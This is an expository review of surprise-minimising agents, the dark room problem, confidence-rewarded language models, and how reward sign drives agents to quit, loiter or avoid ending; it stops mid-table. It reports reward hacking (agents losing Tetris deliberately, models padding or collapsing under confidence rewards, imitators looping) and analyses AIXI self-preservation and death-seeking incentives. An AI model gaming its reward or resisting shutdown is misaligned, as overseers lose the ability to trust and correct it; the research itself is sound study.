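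Suppose an animal lives in a cave and prefers the dark. Its p̃ is 1/3 for darkness and 1/12 for each of the eight sights, so darkness has a surprisal of about 1.6 bits and each sight about 3.6. One of the eight sights lies outside the cave, but the animal doesn't know which. Staying in teaches it nothing, so G is 1.6. Looking out has a surprisal of 3.6 bits but provides 3 bits of information, so G is 0.6 and the animal looks out. If the sight is the same the next day, looking out again would teach it nothing and G would be 3.6, so the animal stays in. For an agent with these preferences, curiosity delays quiescence but does not prevent it, unless the world keeps changing.

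Seth and colleagues say that the information term arises naturally from the mathematics. Yet three of the four, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, argued in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that it does not follow from simply extending free energy into the future. They derived an extension they considered more natural and found that it discourages exploration. Expected free energy equals this quantity minus the information gain, so curiosity is built into its definition. In the cave example, the more natural quantity is 1.6 for staying in and 3.6 for looking out, so the animal never leaves.

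Millidge and colleagues proposed another objective, the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it desires. This objective has a clearer justification and includes the same information term, so they were not arguing against curiosity. But researchers have to choose this objective too, because "minimise free energy in the future" does not specify which quantity to minimise, and an agent's curiosity depends on that quantity.

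Sun and Firestone raise two more objections to the long-run reply. Seth and colleagues do not say how long the long run is, and a day, a lifetime and the history of a species could give different answers. People also do many things that teach them little, such as rereading a favourite poem or, when terminally ill, taking a long-awaited trip that can hardly improve many future predictions. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail. They call the free energy principle a framework for generating testable hypotheses, not a testable hypothesis itself. Sun and Firestone reply that one can still ask which parts of mental life the framework usefully explains.

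The forum essay *The Way You Go Depends A Good Deal On Where You Want To Get* rejects the premise that an agent tries to reduce its future surprise. It argues that an agent can only minimise free energy in the present, and that no action can change what the agent is seeing at this instant. But the agent can immediately change its action, which it also senses, so it takes whichever action is least surprising given where it expects to end up.

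Suppose an agent expects with 90% probability to enter a room containing good food, and with 10% probability to enter a dark one. Going towards the food carries about 0.15 bits of surprise, and going towards the dark carries 3.3. If the food could be any of sixteen equally likely dishes, opening the door would bring another 4 bits, but that later surprise doesn't affect the choice. The example distinguishes minimising present surprise from planning to reduce future surprise. The explanation still relies on the agent expecting to choose food, and the essay acknowledges that a creature that liked darkness might expect the opposite.

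### Expectations that work as goals

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, make the connection with goals explicit by defining the utility of an outcome as the logarithm of its prior probability. These priors represent the agent's goals and stay fixed whatever it observes. The value of a plan is the average utility of its outcomes plus their entropy, so a plan gains some value by spreading probability across several outcomes.

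If an agent likes two chocolate bars equally, each has a prior of 1/2 and a utility of −1 bit. Always choosing the same bar has a value of −1, whereas alternating has a value of 0, because the variety adds 1 bit. If the priors are 0.99 for one car and 0.01 for another, always choosing the favourite has a value of about −0.01 and splitting the choice evenly about −2.3, so the agent does better to stick to its favourite. If the favourite is a dark room instead of a car, the agent will stay in the dark nearly all the time. Schwartenbeck and colleagues regard the dark room problem as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise". That is a reasonable reply for creatures with human expectations, but their formula gives no general reason to expect restlessness.

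Sun and Firestone think that explaining behaviour by fixed expectations does not really replace desires with predictions, because which predictions count as optimistic depends on what the agent wants. An ascetic, for example, might optimistically predict a day of solitary meditation. They also describe someone who predicts drinking too much on a night out and asks friends to intervene. If predictions drive the actions that fulfil them, this one should make the person drink more. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, likewise doubts that a theory with no desires, drives or reward signals can give a biologically plausible account of motivation.

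One solution is to give the agent two models. Millidge and colleagues prefer an objective that compares an accurate model of what is likely to happen with a biased model of what the agent desires. The drinker could then expect a bad night under the first model and prefer a sober one under the second. This resolves the example, but the two models closely resemble belief and desire. That matters little to anyone interested in goals, but it weakens the claim that a single principle explains everything we do.

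Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, found that researchers had given hardly any attention to how an agent's preferences should be chosen. They compared four agents that had to find their way through a simple grid. Some had stronger goals than others, and some also had intermediate goals. Agents with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how the environment worked. The preferences thus affected how much an agent explored as well as where it was trying to go.

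Some people may even prefer the dark room. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander passes on a suggestion from Andrés Gómez Emilsson that sitting quietly in the dark is wonderful for anyone who can concentrate well enough. Experienced meditators whom Alexander knows describe intense bliss from shutting out every stimulus but one. These are personal reports, and meditators do get up afterwards, but the reports make it harder to assume that minds inevitably dislike an empty room.

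A goal of minimising surprise can therefore lead to either quiescence or activity, depending on what the agent expects. Counting every ranking of the nine views equally, as Turner and colleagues do with rewards, would put darkness first in only one ninth of the rankings. But expectations are not random when they come from evolution, or from the programmers who have since trained artificial agents to avoid surprise. An agent that did expect darkness might also have to guard it, like the robot rewarded for a dark corridor.

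## Artificial agents trained to avoid surprise

Researchers have built agents that are rewarded only for avoiding surprise, so they can test whether such an agent stays in a room when placed there. The best-known method is surprise minimizing reinforcement learning (SMiRL). Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) used it to train agents on Tetris, Doom and several balancing tasks without rewarding them for winning or staying upright.

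### How SMiRL works

A SMiRL agent starts each episode with no expectations and forms them as it goes along. Each step has four parts:

1. The policy chooses an action. Its inputs are the current state, a model of the states the agent has seen so far in this episode, and the number of steps taken.
2. The environment moves to a new state.
3. The agent receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that its model gives to the new state, which is minus the surprise.
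4. The agent adds the new state to its record and refits the model.

After a batch of episodes, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The policy needs the model as an input because the same state can be familiar at one point in an episode and strange at another.

In Tetris, the model stores the fraction of past frames in which each square of the board was full. If a square was full in one frame out of ten, finding it empty gives about 0.15 bits of surprise and finding it full gives 3.3. The agent's reward for a frame is minus the total surprise over the whole board.

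An action also changes what the agent will find familiar later, so accepting some surprise now can reduce it in the future, as Seth and colleagues argued about leaving the dark room. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot outdoors in changeable weather. Building a shelter exposes it to unfamiliar sights, but the view from inside then varies much less.

Friston's reply to the dark room problem relied on expectations that resist change through learning. A SMiRL agent has no such expectations, so if the dark room objection applies to any agent, it should apply to this one.

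### Tetris, Doom and a cliff edge

The Tetris board was 4 squares wide and 10 high, with pieces made of three squares. After 3,000 rounds of training, the surprise-avoiding agent no longer lost, matching an agent trained directly to avoid losing. Clearing rows keeps the board low and similar from frame to frame, whereas unattended pieces pile up in ever-changing patterns. Two novelty-seeking agents built increasingly varied patterns, and their play got worse.

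In the two Doom scenarios, enemies throw fireballs at the agent. The agent learned to dodge them because an exploding fireball produces an unusual image.

In one balancing task, a simulated humanoid started by sliding towards a cliff at 1 metre per second and learned to brace against the ground and stop at the edge. In two others, it learned to stay on a pedestal while random forces pushed it and boxes flew at it, and to jump forward on a treadmill to avoid being carried off the back. Falls became less common in all three tasks. In a separate task, Berseth and colleagues added the reward for avoiding surprise to an ordinary reward for walking, and the humanoid learned faster and fell less.

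Avoiding surprise did not make the agents good at looking for quiet places. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent could be safe only in a far room, behind doors that moved between episodes. Trained with the SMiRL reward alone, it did not reach that room. With an added bonus for visiting new places, it learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise early in the episode but much less later.

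Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, found a similar limit in a simulation where an agent set electricity prices for office workers. Adding a reward for avoiding surprise, with a weight of 0.12, cut training from about 110,000 steps to 50,000. With a weight of 0.25 or more, the agent settled on worse prices than it did without the added reward, perhaps because it explored too little.

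### The agents that preferred to lose

According to an appendix to the SMiRL paper, agents in Doom learned to end the episode as soon as possible, because that returned them to a familiar starting state. To prevent this, Berseth and colleagues had to make them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, an agent could keep surprise low by quickly stacking its pieces in a single tower and losing. The researchers therefore changed the game so that losing cleared the board without ending the episode or resetting the agent's record of past states.

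The agent thus played Tetris well only when it could not end the episode early. The skill was real, but the surprise reward by itself favoured quiescence in these games, in the form of early termination. The Tetris reward can never be above zero, so a longer game could never raise the total. The cliff and pedestal results were more robust, since the humanoid still learned to fall less when the researchers held the episode length constant.

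### When doing nothing is enough

Berseth and colleagues distinguish between stable and unstable environments. In a stable environment, the agent stays within a narrow range of states unless it does something purposeful. In an unstable one, disruptive new events happen whatever the agent does, so it needs skill and constant work to keep its situation predictable.

Researchers compared the entropy of the states visited by a surprise minimiser, a novelty seeker and an agent acting at random. In an unstable environment, random behaviour already produces about as much variety as novelty seeking, so only surprise minimisation changes the entropy much. In Tetris, surprise minimisation lowered entropy by 11.9 relative to random play, while novelty seeking raised it by 1.5. In the Atari game Berzerk, by contrast, surprise minimisation lowered entropy by only 2.9, while novelty seeking raised it by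 17.2.

In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) gave the same surprise-minimising reward to agents in two simple worlds. The agent stood still in a maze where nothing else moved, but in a field of randomly moving butterflies it went around catching them.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a butterfly hops at random among eight squares, so that each frame carries 3 bits of surprise. An agent that ignores it for 100 steps accumulates 300 bits. If chasing it takes ten steps and doubles the surprise to 6 bits per frame, because the agent's own position is also changing, then catching it produces 60 bits, plus some more while the model adjusts to the empty field. In the static maze, standing still produces almost no surprise and any movement adds some, so the agent has no reason to move.

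These experiments show that the same objective can produce stillness or activity, depending on how much the surroundings disturb the agent. The agent also has to be able to do something about the disturbance. In the Atari games Space Invaders and Seaquest, Hugessen and colleagues found that an agent trained on the game's score experienced about as much entropy as one that acted at random, so controlling entropy was a poor guide to playing well.

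Berseth and colleagues note that what surprises an agent also depends on which types of observation it receives. An agent that could not see the butterflies would presumably have no reason to catch them.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

Curiosity-driven agents have roughly the opposite reward. They predict the result of each action and receive more reward when the prediction is wrong. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained such agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without giving them the score or telling them when a game had ended. The agents still scored higher than random play in 70 to 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on how they encoded the screen. When curious agents controlled both sides in a game of Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

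The curious agents also avoided dying. Death sent them back to the start of the game, where they earned little reward because they had seen it so often that they could predict it well. The same familiarity led the SMiRL agents in Doom to try to lose. Neither kind of agent was rewarded for survival, so the curious agents' apparent self-preservation came from their reward for unpredictability.

Curious agents, which seek surprise, can also get stuck. Suppose a television shows one of eight channels at random whenever the agent presses a button. Even with a perfect model, the agent gets 3 bits of surprise from every press, but none from a room it has fully learned. If it seeks only surprise, it could stay in front of the television forever and explore little more than an agent that stays in a dark room.

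Burda and colleagues tested this "noisy TV" problem in a nine-room maze, where the agent was also rewarded for reaching the farthest room. Without the television, it usually learned to get there. With the television, it learned much more slowly, although in long runs it sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. An agent with another reward to pursue can therefore sometimes overcome the distraction of a random screen.

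### Switching between the two

Surprise seeking fails in some environments and surprise avoidance in others, so one remedy is to use both. Hugessen and colleagues describe earlier methods that alternated between the two on a fixed schedule, either by setting two players against each other or by giving one agent two sets of skills. Their own agent chooses an objective before each episode with a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error which option works best.

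The bandit favours the objective that moves entropy furthest, up or down, from what a random agent experiences. For example, if random behaviour gives an entropy of 100, and avoiding surprise lowers it to 95 while seeking surprise raises it to 160, then the two objectives score 5% and 60%, so the agent will mostly seek surprise.

The switching agent, which learned whether to seek or avoid surprise, worked well in the simple worlds. It learned to seek surprise in the maze and avoid it in Tetris. On a large butterfly map, it avoided surprise and caught more than half the butterflies. On a small map, it learned to leave them alone, although even a random agent caught most of them. In the Atari game Freeway, an agent that only avoided surprise scored zero. The switching agent scored slightly higher than one that only sought surprise, but lower than one trained on the score.

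The bandit's score measures how much the agent influences the variety in its surroundings. This stops the agent from staying still in the maze, but it does so by bringing the agent's objective closer to a reward for control.

### Language models rewarded for their own confidence

A similar reward appeared in language-model training in 2025. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The entropy of these probabilities is the average surprise of a token drawn from them. Rewarding low entropy therefore rewards confidence, whether or not the answer is right.

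At first, this works well. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 30 problems from a difficult school mathematics competition, without showing it the answers. Its accuracy on those problems rose from 11% to 27%, whereas a reward only for formatting the answer correctly raised it to 15.6%. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used a related measure called self-certainty, which is high when the model's probabilities are far from uniform. A three-billion-parameter model improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on a mathematics test, close to the 63.6% it reached when trained with correct answers.

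Confidence can help because models tend to be more confident when they are right. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), it helps only if the model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability and its confidence correlates with correctness on the problems in question.

When Zhao and colleagues rewarded low entropy in a smaller model that already tended to repeat itself, the model collapsed after a few updates and produced the same character whatever the prompt. This is close to a text version of a dark room. After the prompt, the model reads only tokens it has just written, so nothing from outside interrupts the repetition. In this respect, writing an answer is more like the static maze than Tetris.

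The form of collapse depends on how researchers measure confidence. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five rewards derived from a model's own outputs. One was the probability of the whole answer, the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer scores 0.35 and a hundred-token answer scores 0.00003, so the model learned to give short answers. Rewards that averaged over tokens removed this penalty on length, but the model could then raise its score by padding its answers with repetitive, predictable text.

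Another reward went to whichever answer the model gave most often. If that answer has a share p of the probability, one update can raise its share to at most

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of a penalty for departing from the previous policy. With β = 1, a share of 60% can rise to 80% after one update and 92% after two. Correctness does not appear in the formula. He and colleagues proved that, if the most common answer stays the same and its share keeps growing, the model ends up giving that answer every time. They also trained a model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using an entropy reward. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong in only three cases, and in the other 22 the training strengthened whatever verdict it had started with.

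All five rewards improved performance at first and then damaged it. Even with the most stable settings He and colleagues could find, performance collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. Training on a small set of problems could prevent the collapse.

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a faster collapse on programming problems. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four confidence rewards and compared it with the same model trained on whether its programs passed tests.

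| | Early in training | Confidence rewards, step 100 | Correctness reward, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answer, in tokens | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Entropy of answer | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

The best confidence reward reached 16.6% accuracy at step 30, compared with 15.4% for the correctness reward at step 100, but the lead did not last. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. The model had become more confident in both its right and wrong answers, so its confidence had become a less reliable sign of whether an answer was right.

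This seems to conflict with the stable training that Zhao and colleagues reported for self-certainty. But their runs were fairly short, with about 59 updates in one pass through the problems, and they penalised the model for drifting from its starting point, which Jin and colleagues did not do by default. Most of this evidence also comes from models that are small by current standards, and Jin and colleagues found that a model's size affects how soon and how badly it collapses.

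Jin and colleagues also tried to restore their models by switching to the correctness reward for 40 steps. The model recovered to 15.1% when they switched after 50 steps of self-certainty training, but to only 12% when they switched after 105. Models trained on two of the other confidence rewards recovered to 14.2% and 14.8% from the same point. Reinforcement learning works by comparing different attempts at a problem, so it has little to compare once a model's answers are nearly identical.

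## Why the sign of the reward can make ending the best option

The surprise-avoiding agents learned to lose quickly at Tetris because their reward was never above zero, so a longer game could only lower the total. The same thing can happen to any agent that adds up rewards until its episode ends, whatever the rewards are for. A designer can create or remove the problem by adding the same number to every reward.

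### What a constant does to the return

Suppose a policy lasts T steps, and the designer adds a constant c to the reward at each of them. The return rises by

S = c + γc + γ²c + … + γ^(T−1)c

Multiplying S by γ gives the same terms shifted along by one place, so subtracting γS from S leaves only c − γ^T·c. Therefore

S = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

Without discounting, the rise is simply cT. For a policy that never ends, it is c/(1 − γ).

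If every policy lasts equally long, adding a constant c to the reward at each step before the end changes all their totals by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. If some last longer than others, a positive c favours the longer ones and a negative c favours the shorter ones. The steps after the end don't offset this, because their reward stays at zero. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. An agent in a small grid receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, so its best option is to get there as quickly as possible. If the reward is +1 per step instead, every optimal policy avoids the goal.

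The problem disappears in tasks that never end. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) points out that adding a constant c to every reward in such a task changes the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the same. The constant can still affect how well an agent learns. In a queue-management task, a standard algorithm learned at very different rates depending on whether −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 was added to all the rewards.

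### Quit, work or loiter

In a simple example, an agent can complete a task that takes 20 steps and gives a reward of 15 at the end, leave at once for a return of 0, or loiter until a time limit of 100 steps. There is no discounting, and only the reward for each step varies.

| Reward per step | Leave at once | Do the task | Loiter to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −5 | −100 |
| 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
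| +1 | 0 | 35 | 100 |

The agent quits in the first case, works in the second and loiters in the third, although the task, the prize and the agent's abilities are the same in all three. Quitting becomes the best option once the penalty per step exceeds 0.75, and loitering beats doing the task straight away once the reward per step exceeds about 0.19.

If the agent can put the task off, even a tiny positive reward per step causes delay. At +1 per step, it could wait 80 steps and finish the task just as time runs out, earning a return of 115.

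Discounting makes the agent more likely to quit and less likely to loiter. At γ = 0.9, the prize is worth about 2.0 at the start. A reward of +1 per step adds 8.8 to the return from the task and 10.0 to the return from loitering, so doing the task is better, with a total return of 10.8 against 10.0. The agent now loiters only if the reward per step is above about 1.67, but it quits if the reward per step is below about −0.23.

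The designer can remove this effect by applying the per-step penalty in the end state too. Suppose an agent that leaves or finishes early still receives −1 for each remaining step up to the limit. Leaving and loitering then both return −100, and completing the task returns −85. Completing the task is therefore better by 15, the same margin as when there is no per-step penalty.

Uncertainty about where a move will lead makes the change more gradual. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) gives thresholds for the grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook, where one exit has a reward of +1 and the other −1. The robot starts five moves from the good exit and four from the bad one. If the penalty per step is more than about 1.63, the robot heads for the bad exit. If the penalty is between about 0.09 and 0.43, it takes the shortest route to the good exit and accepts some risk of falling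 into the bad one. As the penalty approaches zero, it takes longer detours to avoid that risk. If each step has a positive reward, it avoids both exits indefinitely.

### A constant that human comparisons leave open

Designers often show people pairs of short clips of behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to the answers instead of writing one themselves. In the usual model, the probability that a person prefers clip 1 depends on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. If both clips last ten steps, adding c to every reward adds 10c to each total, and the difference stays the same.

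The answers therefore fit two reward functions equally well, one that leads the agent to the goal and one that keeps it away. Knox and colleagues write that they met this problem in their own experiments, where agents in grid worlds with variable episode lengths performed catastrophically badly without a workaround. They suggest the problem may partly explain why researchers so often force every episode to have the same length.

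Their alternative assumes that people judge how far each clip departs from the best available behaviour. In a task where finishing is good, they would then judge a step towards the goal as better than a step away from it. Adding a large enough constant to the reward would reverse that judgement, so the comparisons carry information about the constant. This relies on people recognising good behaviour, which is harder in domains they know little about.

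### Death as missing probability

Gao mentions in a lecture that the discount factor can be read as a risk of ending. For example, γ = 0.9 could stand for a 10% chance, at every step, that the agent doesn't reach the next one. Any rewards it would have earned after that point count as zero. Martin and colleagues found something similar in the mathematics of AIXI, an idealised learning agent, although nobody had put it there deliberately.

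AIXI treats computer programs as hypotheses about the world and averages their predictions, giving simpler programs more weight. Some programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. AIXI therefore has to include them, so its probabilities can sum to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as AIXI's chance of dying.

To prove that this is equivalent to a death state, they add one new observation to the environment. Its probability is exactly the missing amount, so the probabilities now add up to 1. It carries a reward of zero and, once it has occurred, repeats for ever. Every policy keeps the same expected return, because each new term in the sum is a probability multiplied by zero. An agent that maximises reward therefore behaves the same way in both environments.

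Their results about self-preservation assume that the agent already knows its environment and that at least one available action has a value other than zero. An action that leads to certain death has a value of zero, since no rewards follow it. If rewards are never negative, the action with a nonzero value must be worth more than zero, so the agent avoids death. If all rewards are negative, every way of staying alive is worth less than zero, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever it has one.

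These theorems concern certain death. When death is only a risk, an agent may accept that risk even though all its rewards are positive. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a "perilous" environment with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but half the time the run ends before the reward arrives. The rewards at successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent plays safe.

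Subtracting 0.6 from both rewards leaves them at 0.4 and 1.4. Playing safe is then worth 0.4 and taking the risk is worth about 0.47, so the agent switches to an action that will probably end its run within a step or two, even though both rewards are still positive. If an action is certain to end the run, the sign of the rewards determines whether the agent should take it. Otherwise, the choice depends on how large the rewards are relative to the difference between them.

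Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't ordinarily change an agent's choices. When the probabilities add up to 1 at every step, each policy receives the constant for the whole of the future, so all policies gain equally. When some probability is missing, a policy receives the constant only while the agent survives. In the perilous environment, the safe policy receives all of it and the risky policy a third, so subtracting 0.6 from the rewards lowers the safe policy's value by 0.6 and the risky policy's by 0.2. Multiplying by a positive number still doesn't change the agent's choices, because the reward for death stays at zero. Adding a constant wouldn't change them either if the designer modelled death explicitly and shifted its reward along with the rest.

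Martin and colleagues say the reward range is, in a sense, a setting for the agent's self-preservation drive, and they tentatively suggest using that range as a safety device. They warn that agents people actually build may behave differently.

### Why survivors grow confident

AIXI does not know its environment at the start and has to learn how dangerous that environment is. Its evidence about the danger is lopsided, because an agent cannot learn from its own death.

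Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. Their predictions differ only in the chance of death at each step, which is 10% under the first and zero under the second. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 0.9, and only the agent's death could raise them. The probability of the first hypothesis falls from 50% to about 11% after 20 steps and about 1% after 44.

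Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this. They compare the true, risky environment with a safe copy in which the probabilities of the outcomes AIXI survives are scaled up to sum to 1. As long as AIXI survives, its belief in the risky environment never rises relative to its belief in the safe copy, and this relative belief falls after every step that carried a risk of death. In the long run, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on its actual path goes to zero, however dangerous that path is. In the example, only about one agent in a hundred would survive 44 steps, so the result describes the beliefs of rare survivors.

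AIXI's confidence that it will survive does not extend to actions it has never tried. Suppose one action is always safe and another is like jumping off a cliff. An AIXI with non-negative rewards that believes the cliff is fatal never jumps, so its experience never weakens that belief. Martin and colleagues write that it learns it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal. It would become sure of its immortality only by taking risks and surviving them.

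An agent with negative rewards has a reason to end, but the same learning process would presumably make it harder to find a way to do so. Each failed attempt to die would be evidence that the method doesn't work, even if it had a real chance of working next time.

### Other readings of the missing probability

Hutter, one of the three researchers behind the death interpretation, has since questioned it. In a 2025 paper, Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. A program that stops making predictions may just be a poor predictor, and the world may continue after its predictions stop.

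One alternative is to treat the gap as a defect and remove it. At each step, the agent ignores hypotheses that make no prediction and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to 1. This removes the possibility of death from the agent's model.

Another interpretation treats the gap as ignorance. If the agent's probabilities add up to 0.9, the remaining 0.1 could belong to any continuation of its history, and the agent has no basis for dividing it up. So the agent has a set of probability distributions rather than one. It needs a rule for choosing between actions, and Wyeth and Hutter study a pessimistic one, which values each policy by the worst distribution in the set.

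Applying all three readings to the perilous environment gives different answers:

| Treatment of the missing half | Safe action | Risky action |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth zero | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 1.33 |
| Defect, repaired by rescaling | 1 | 2 |

Under the second reading, the worst that can follow a gap is a reward of 1 at every later step, the lowest reward in this environment. That is still better than death, so even a pessimistic agent takes the risk. If the lowest possible reward were zero, the worst continuation would be zero forever. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the pessimistic calculation then matches the usual one for AIXI, so the two agents would behave alike.

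The two readings differ again when rewards are negative. An agent that treats the missing probability as death expects zero reward from it, which is better than a negative reward. A pessimistic agent expects the lowest possible reward forever, which is no better than any other outcome, so it has no reason to seek it. Under both alternatives to the death reading, adding a constant to every reward also leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, as usual, because the agent always expects some continuation, whose rewards shift with all the others. Death-seeking in AIXI therefore depends on assigning a fixed value of zero to the missing probability, which is not mathematically required.

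Wyeth and Hutter point out one technical advantage of the pessimistic rule. For a broad class of goals without negative utilities, a program can approximate the value of a policy by steadily raising an estimate. The death reading generally lacks this property when rewards are negative. But they concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and they describe their analysis as exploratory and don't claim to have found the right reading.

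### Whether not existing has a natural zero

In reinforcement learning, a sum that stops after 20 rewards equals the same sum followed by endless zeros. Ending therefore works like a state whose reward is always zero, without anyone having to choose that value.

Common software libraries assume a value of zero after an episode ends because zero seems uninformative. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, argues that zero is uninformative only if rewards average zero. If rewards are mostly negative, the algorithm overvalues endings, including failures.

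In one of Kobayashi's tests, the task was to balance a double pendulum, and letting it fall ended the episode. With the usual positive rewards, one algorithm scored 8,662 on average. When Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward, so that none was positive, the score fell to 35.5. A new method kept the negative rewards but gave endings a deliberately low value instead of zero, and the score rose to 8,132. A real robot that had to swing from a bar also received only negative rewards, and drawing too much current ended the attempt, so when endings were valued at zero, it learned to overload its motors as fast as possible.

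Kobayashi also remarks that, in theory, adding a constant to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This is true of a task that never ends, but in the pendulum task the reward is zero after a fall, so the constant changes the optimal policy. The agent may therefore have scored poorly because it learned the optimal policy for the rewards it was given.

Using an agent's average reward as the zero point would make ending attractive only to an agent that was doing worse than usual, but Naik and colleagues explain why this doesn't work for tasks that end. The long-run average reward is undefined in those tasks, and subtracting an average can remove the agent's reason to reach the goal. This happens in the grid where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, because subtracting the average of −1 makes every reward zero.

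An agent can choose between continuing and ending by ranking the two, without needing a zero point. Adding the same constant to the value of every outcome, including the agent's own absence, doesn't change the ranking. If the agent's goal concerns the world, the value of its absence also depends on what happens afterwards. A robot whose goal is for a lamp to stay lit might rank being switched off while the lamp is lit above staying on while it is broken. Wyeth and Hutter's generalised AIXI allows for this because a designer can assign any value to a history that stops, provided that values don't jump abruptly as histories grow longer.

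The supposed value of zero for ending is even harder to find in real systems, because in training it applies only to the end of an episode. Many systems receive no rewards in use, so no calculation compares running with being switched off. Training with negative rewards may leave a system with a habit of stopping early, but that habit would not show that the system values being switched off at zero.

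## Trained agents that ended or froze their episodes

An agent that ends its episodes early or stands still may have found the best policy for its reward. It may also have got stuck on a poor policy during training, or been trained with software that assigned the wrong value to the end of an episode. The cause matters for predicting what more capable agents will do. Better training should help a stuck agent find a better policy, but it will make an agent stop more reliably if the reward favours stopping.

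### Imitators that loop or leave early

Many of the clearest cases come from adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations without a hand-written reward. A separate network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that each move came from the expert, and the agent's reward rises with D.

The designer still has to choose a formula that turns D into a reward. One common choice, log D, is never positive. Because the software usually gives zero reward after an episode ends, log D produces termination bias. Another common choice, −log(1 − D), is never negative and produces the opposite, survival bias. The agent is drawn to prolong the episode because each further step can add reward.

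Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with a task that has three states. The expert always goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, but the agent can also go back from state 2 to state 1. Suppose the agent goes back once before finishing, making four moves to the expert's two. Half of its moves go from state 1 to state 2, as do half of the expert's, so a fully trained discriminator gives those moves D = 1/2. Only a quarter of its moves lead to the goal, compared with half of the expert's, so moves to the goal get D = 2/3. The expert never goes back, so going back gets D = 0.

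With base-10 logarithms, the rewards are about 0.30 for moving to state 2, 0.48 for reaching the goal and zero for going back. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns 0.77 and the detour returns 1.06. Going back and forth forever would return about 15. Retraining the discriminator would not help, because half the agent's moves would still go from state 1 to state 2.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) shows with a simpler calculation that this can happen even when the agent discounts future rewards heavily. Suppose every expert move earns 1 and every other move earns zero. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and earn 1. If it alternates between a wrong move and a right one, it earns a discounted total of γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ²). This total exceeds 1 whenever the discount factor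 γ is above about 0.62, and designers usually set γ close to 1.

Agents can also end episodes too early. In a related method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the reward is log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. At the start of training, the agent's moves are very different from the expert's, so the discriminator easily distinguishes them and most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues write that agents commonly learn to finish the episode early to avoid further penalties, instead of trying to imitate the expert. Ending the episode is a good response to those rewards. The error is in the terminal state's value of zero, which comes from a software convention rather than the demonstrations.

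They fix this by learning a reward for the terminal state too. They add a flag that marks the state after the end, and the discriminator scores that state like any other. If the expert's episodes end at a goal, the agent earns a good reward for reaching the end. If the expert keeps going, an agent that falls over doesn't earn that reward. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block. The agent failed completely with the never-negative reward and no special treatment of endings, even with 600 human demonstrations, but quickly learned to imitate them with the learned terminal reward.

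Survival bias can also be mistaken for skill. In Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot has to hop forward, and the episode ends if it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every move, so the agent received the same positive reward at each step and learned nothing about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score.

### Several ways to finish

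A learned terminal reward works less well when an episode can end in more than one way. Jena and colleagues compared several rewards in five small grid worlds. In two of them, an empty room and a room with a locked door, only reaching the goal ended the episode. In the other three, mistakes could also end it. These mistakes were opening any of four doors except the red one, opening a blue door before a red one, and stepping in lava. The table gives the share of 60 test episodes in which the agent completed the task.

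| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Four doors | Red door, then blue | Lava |
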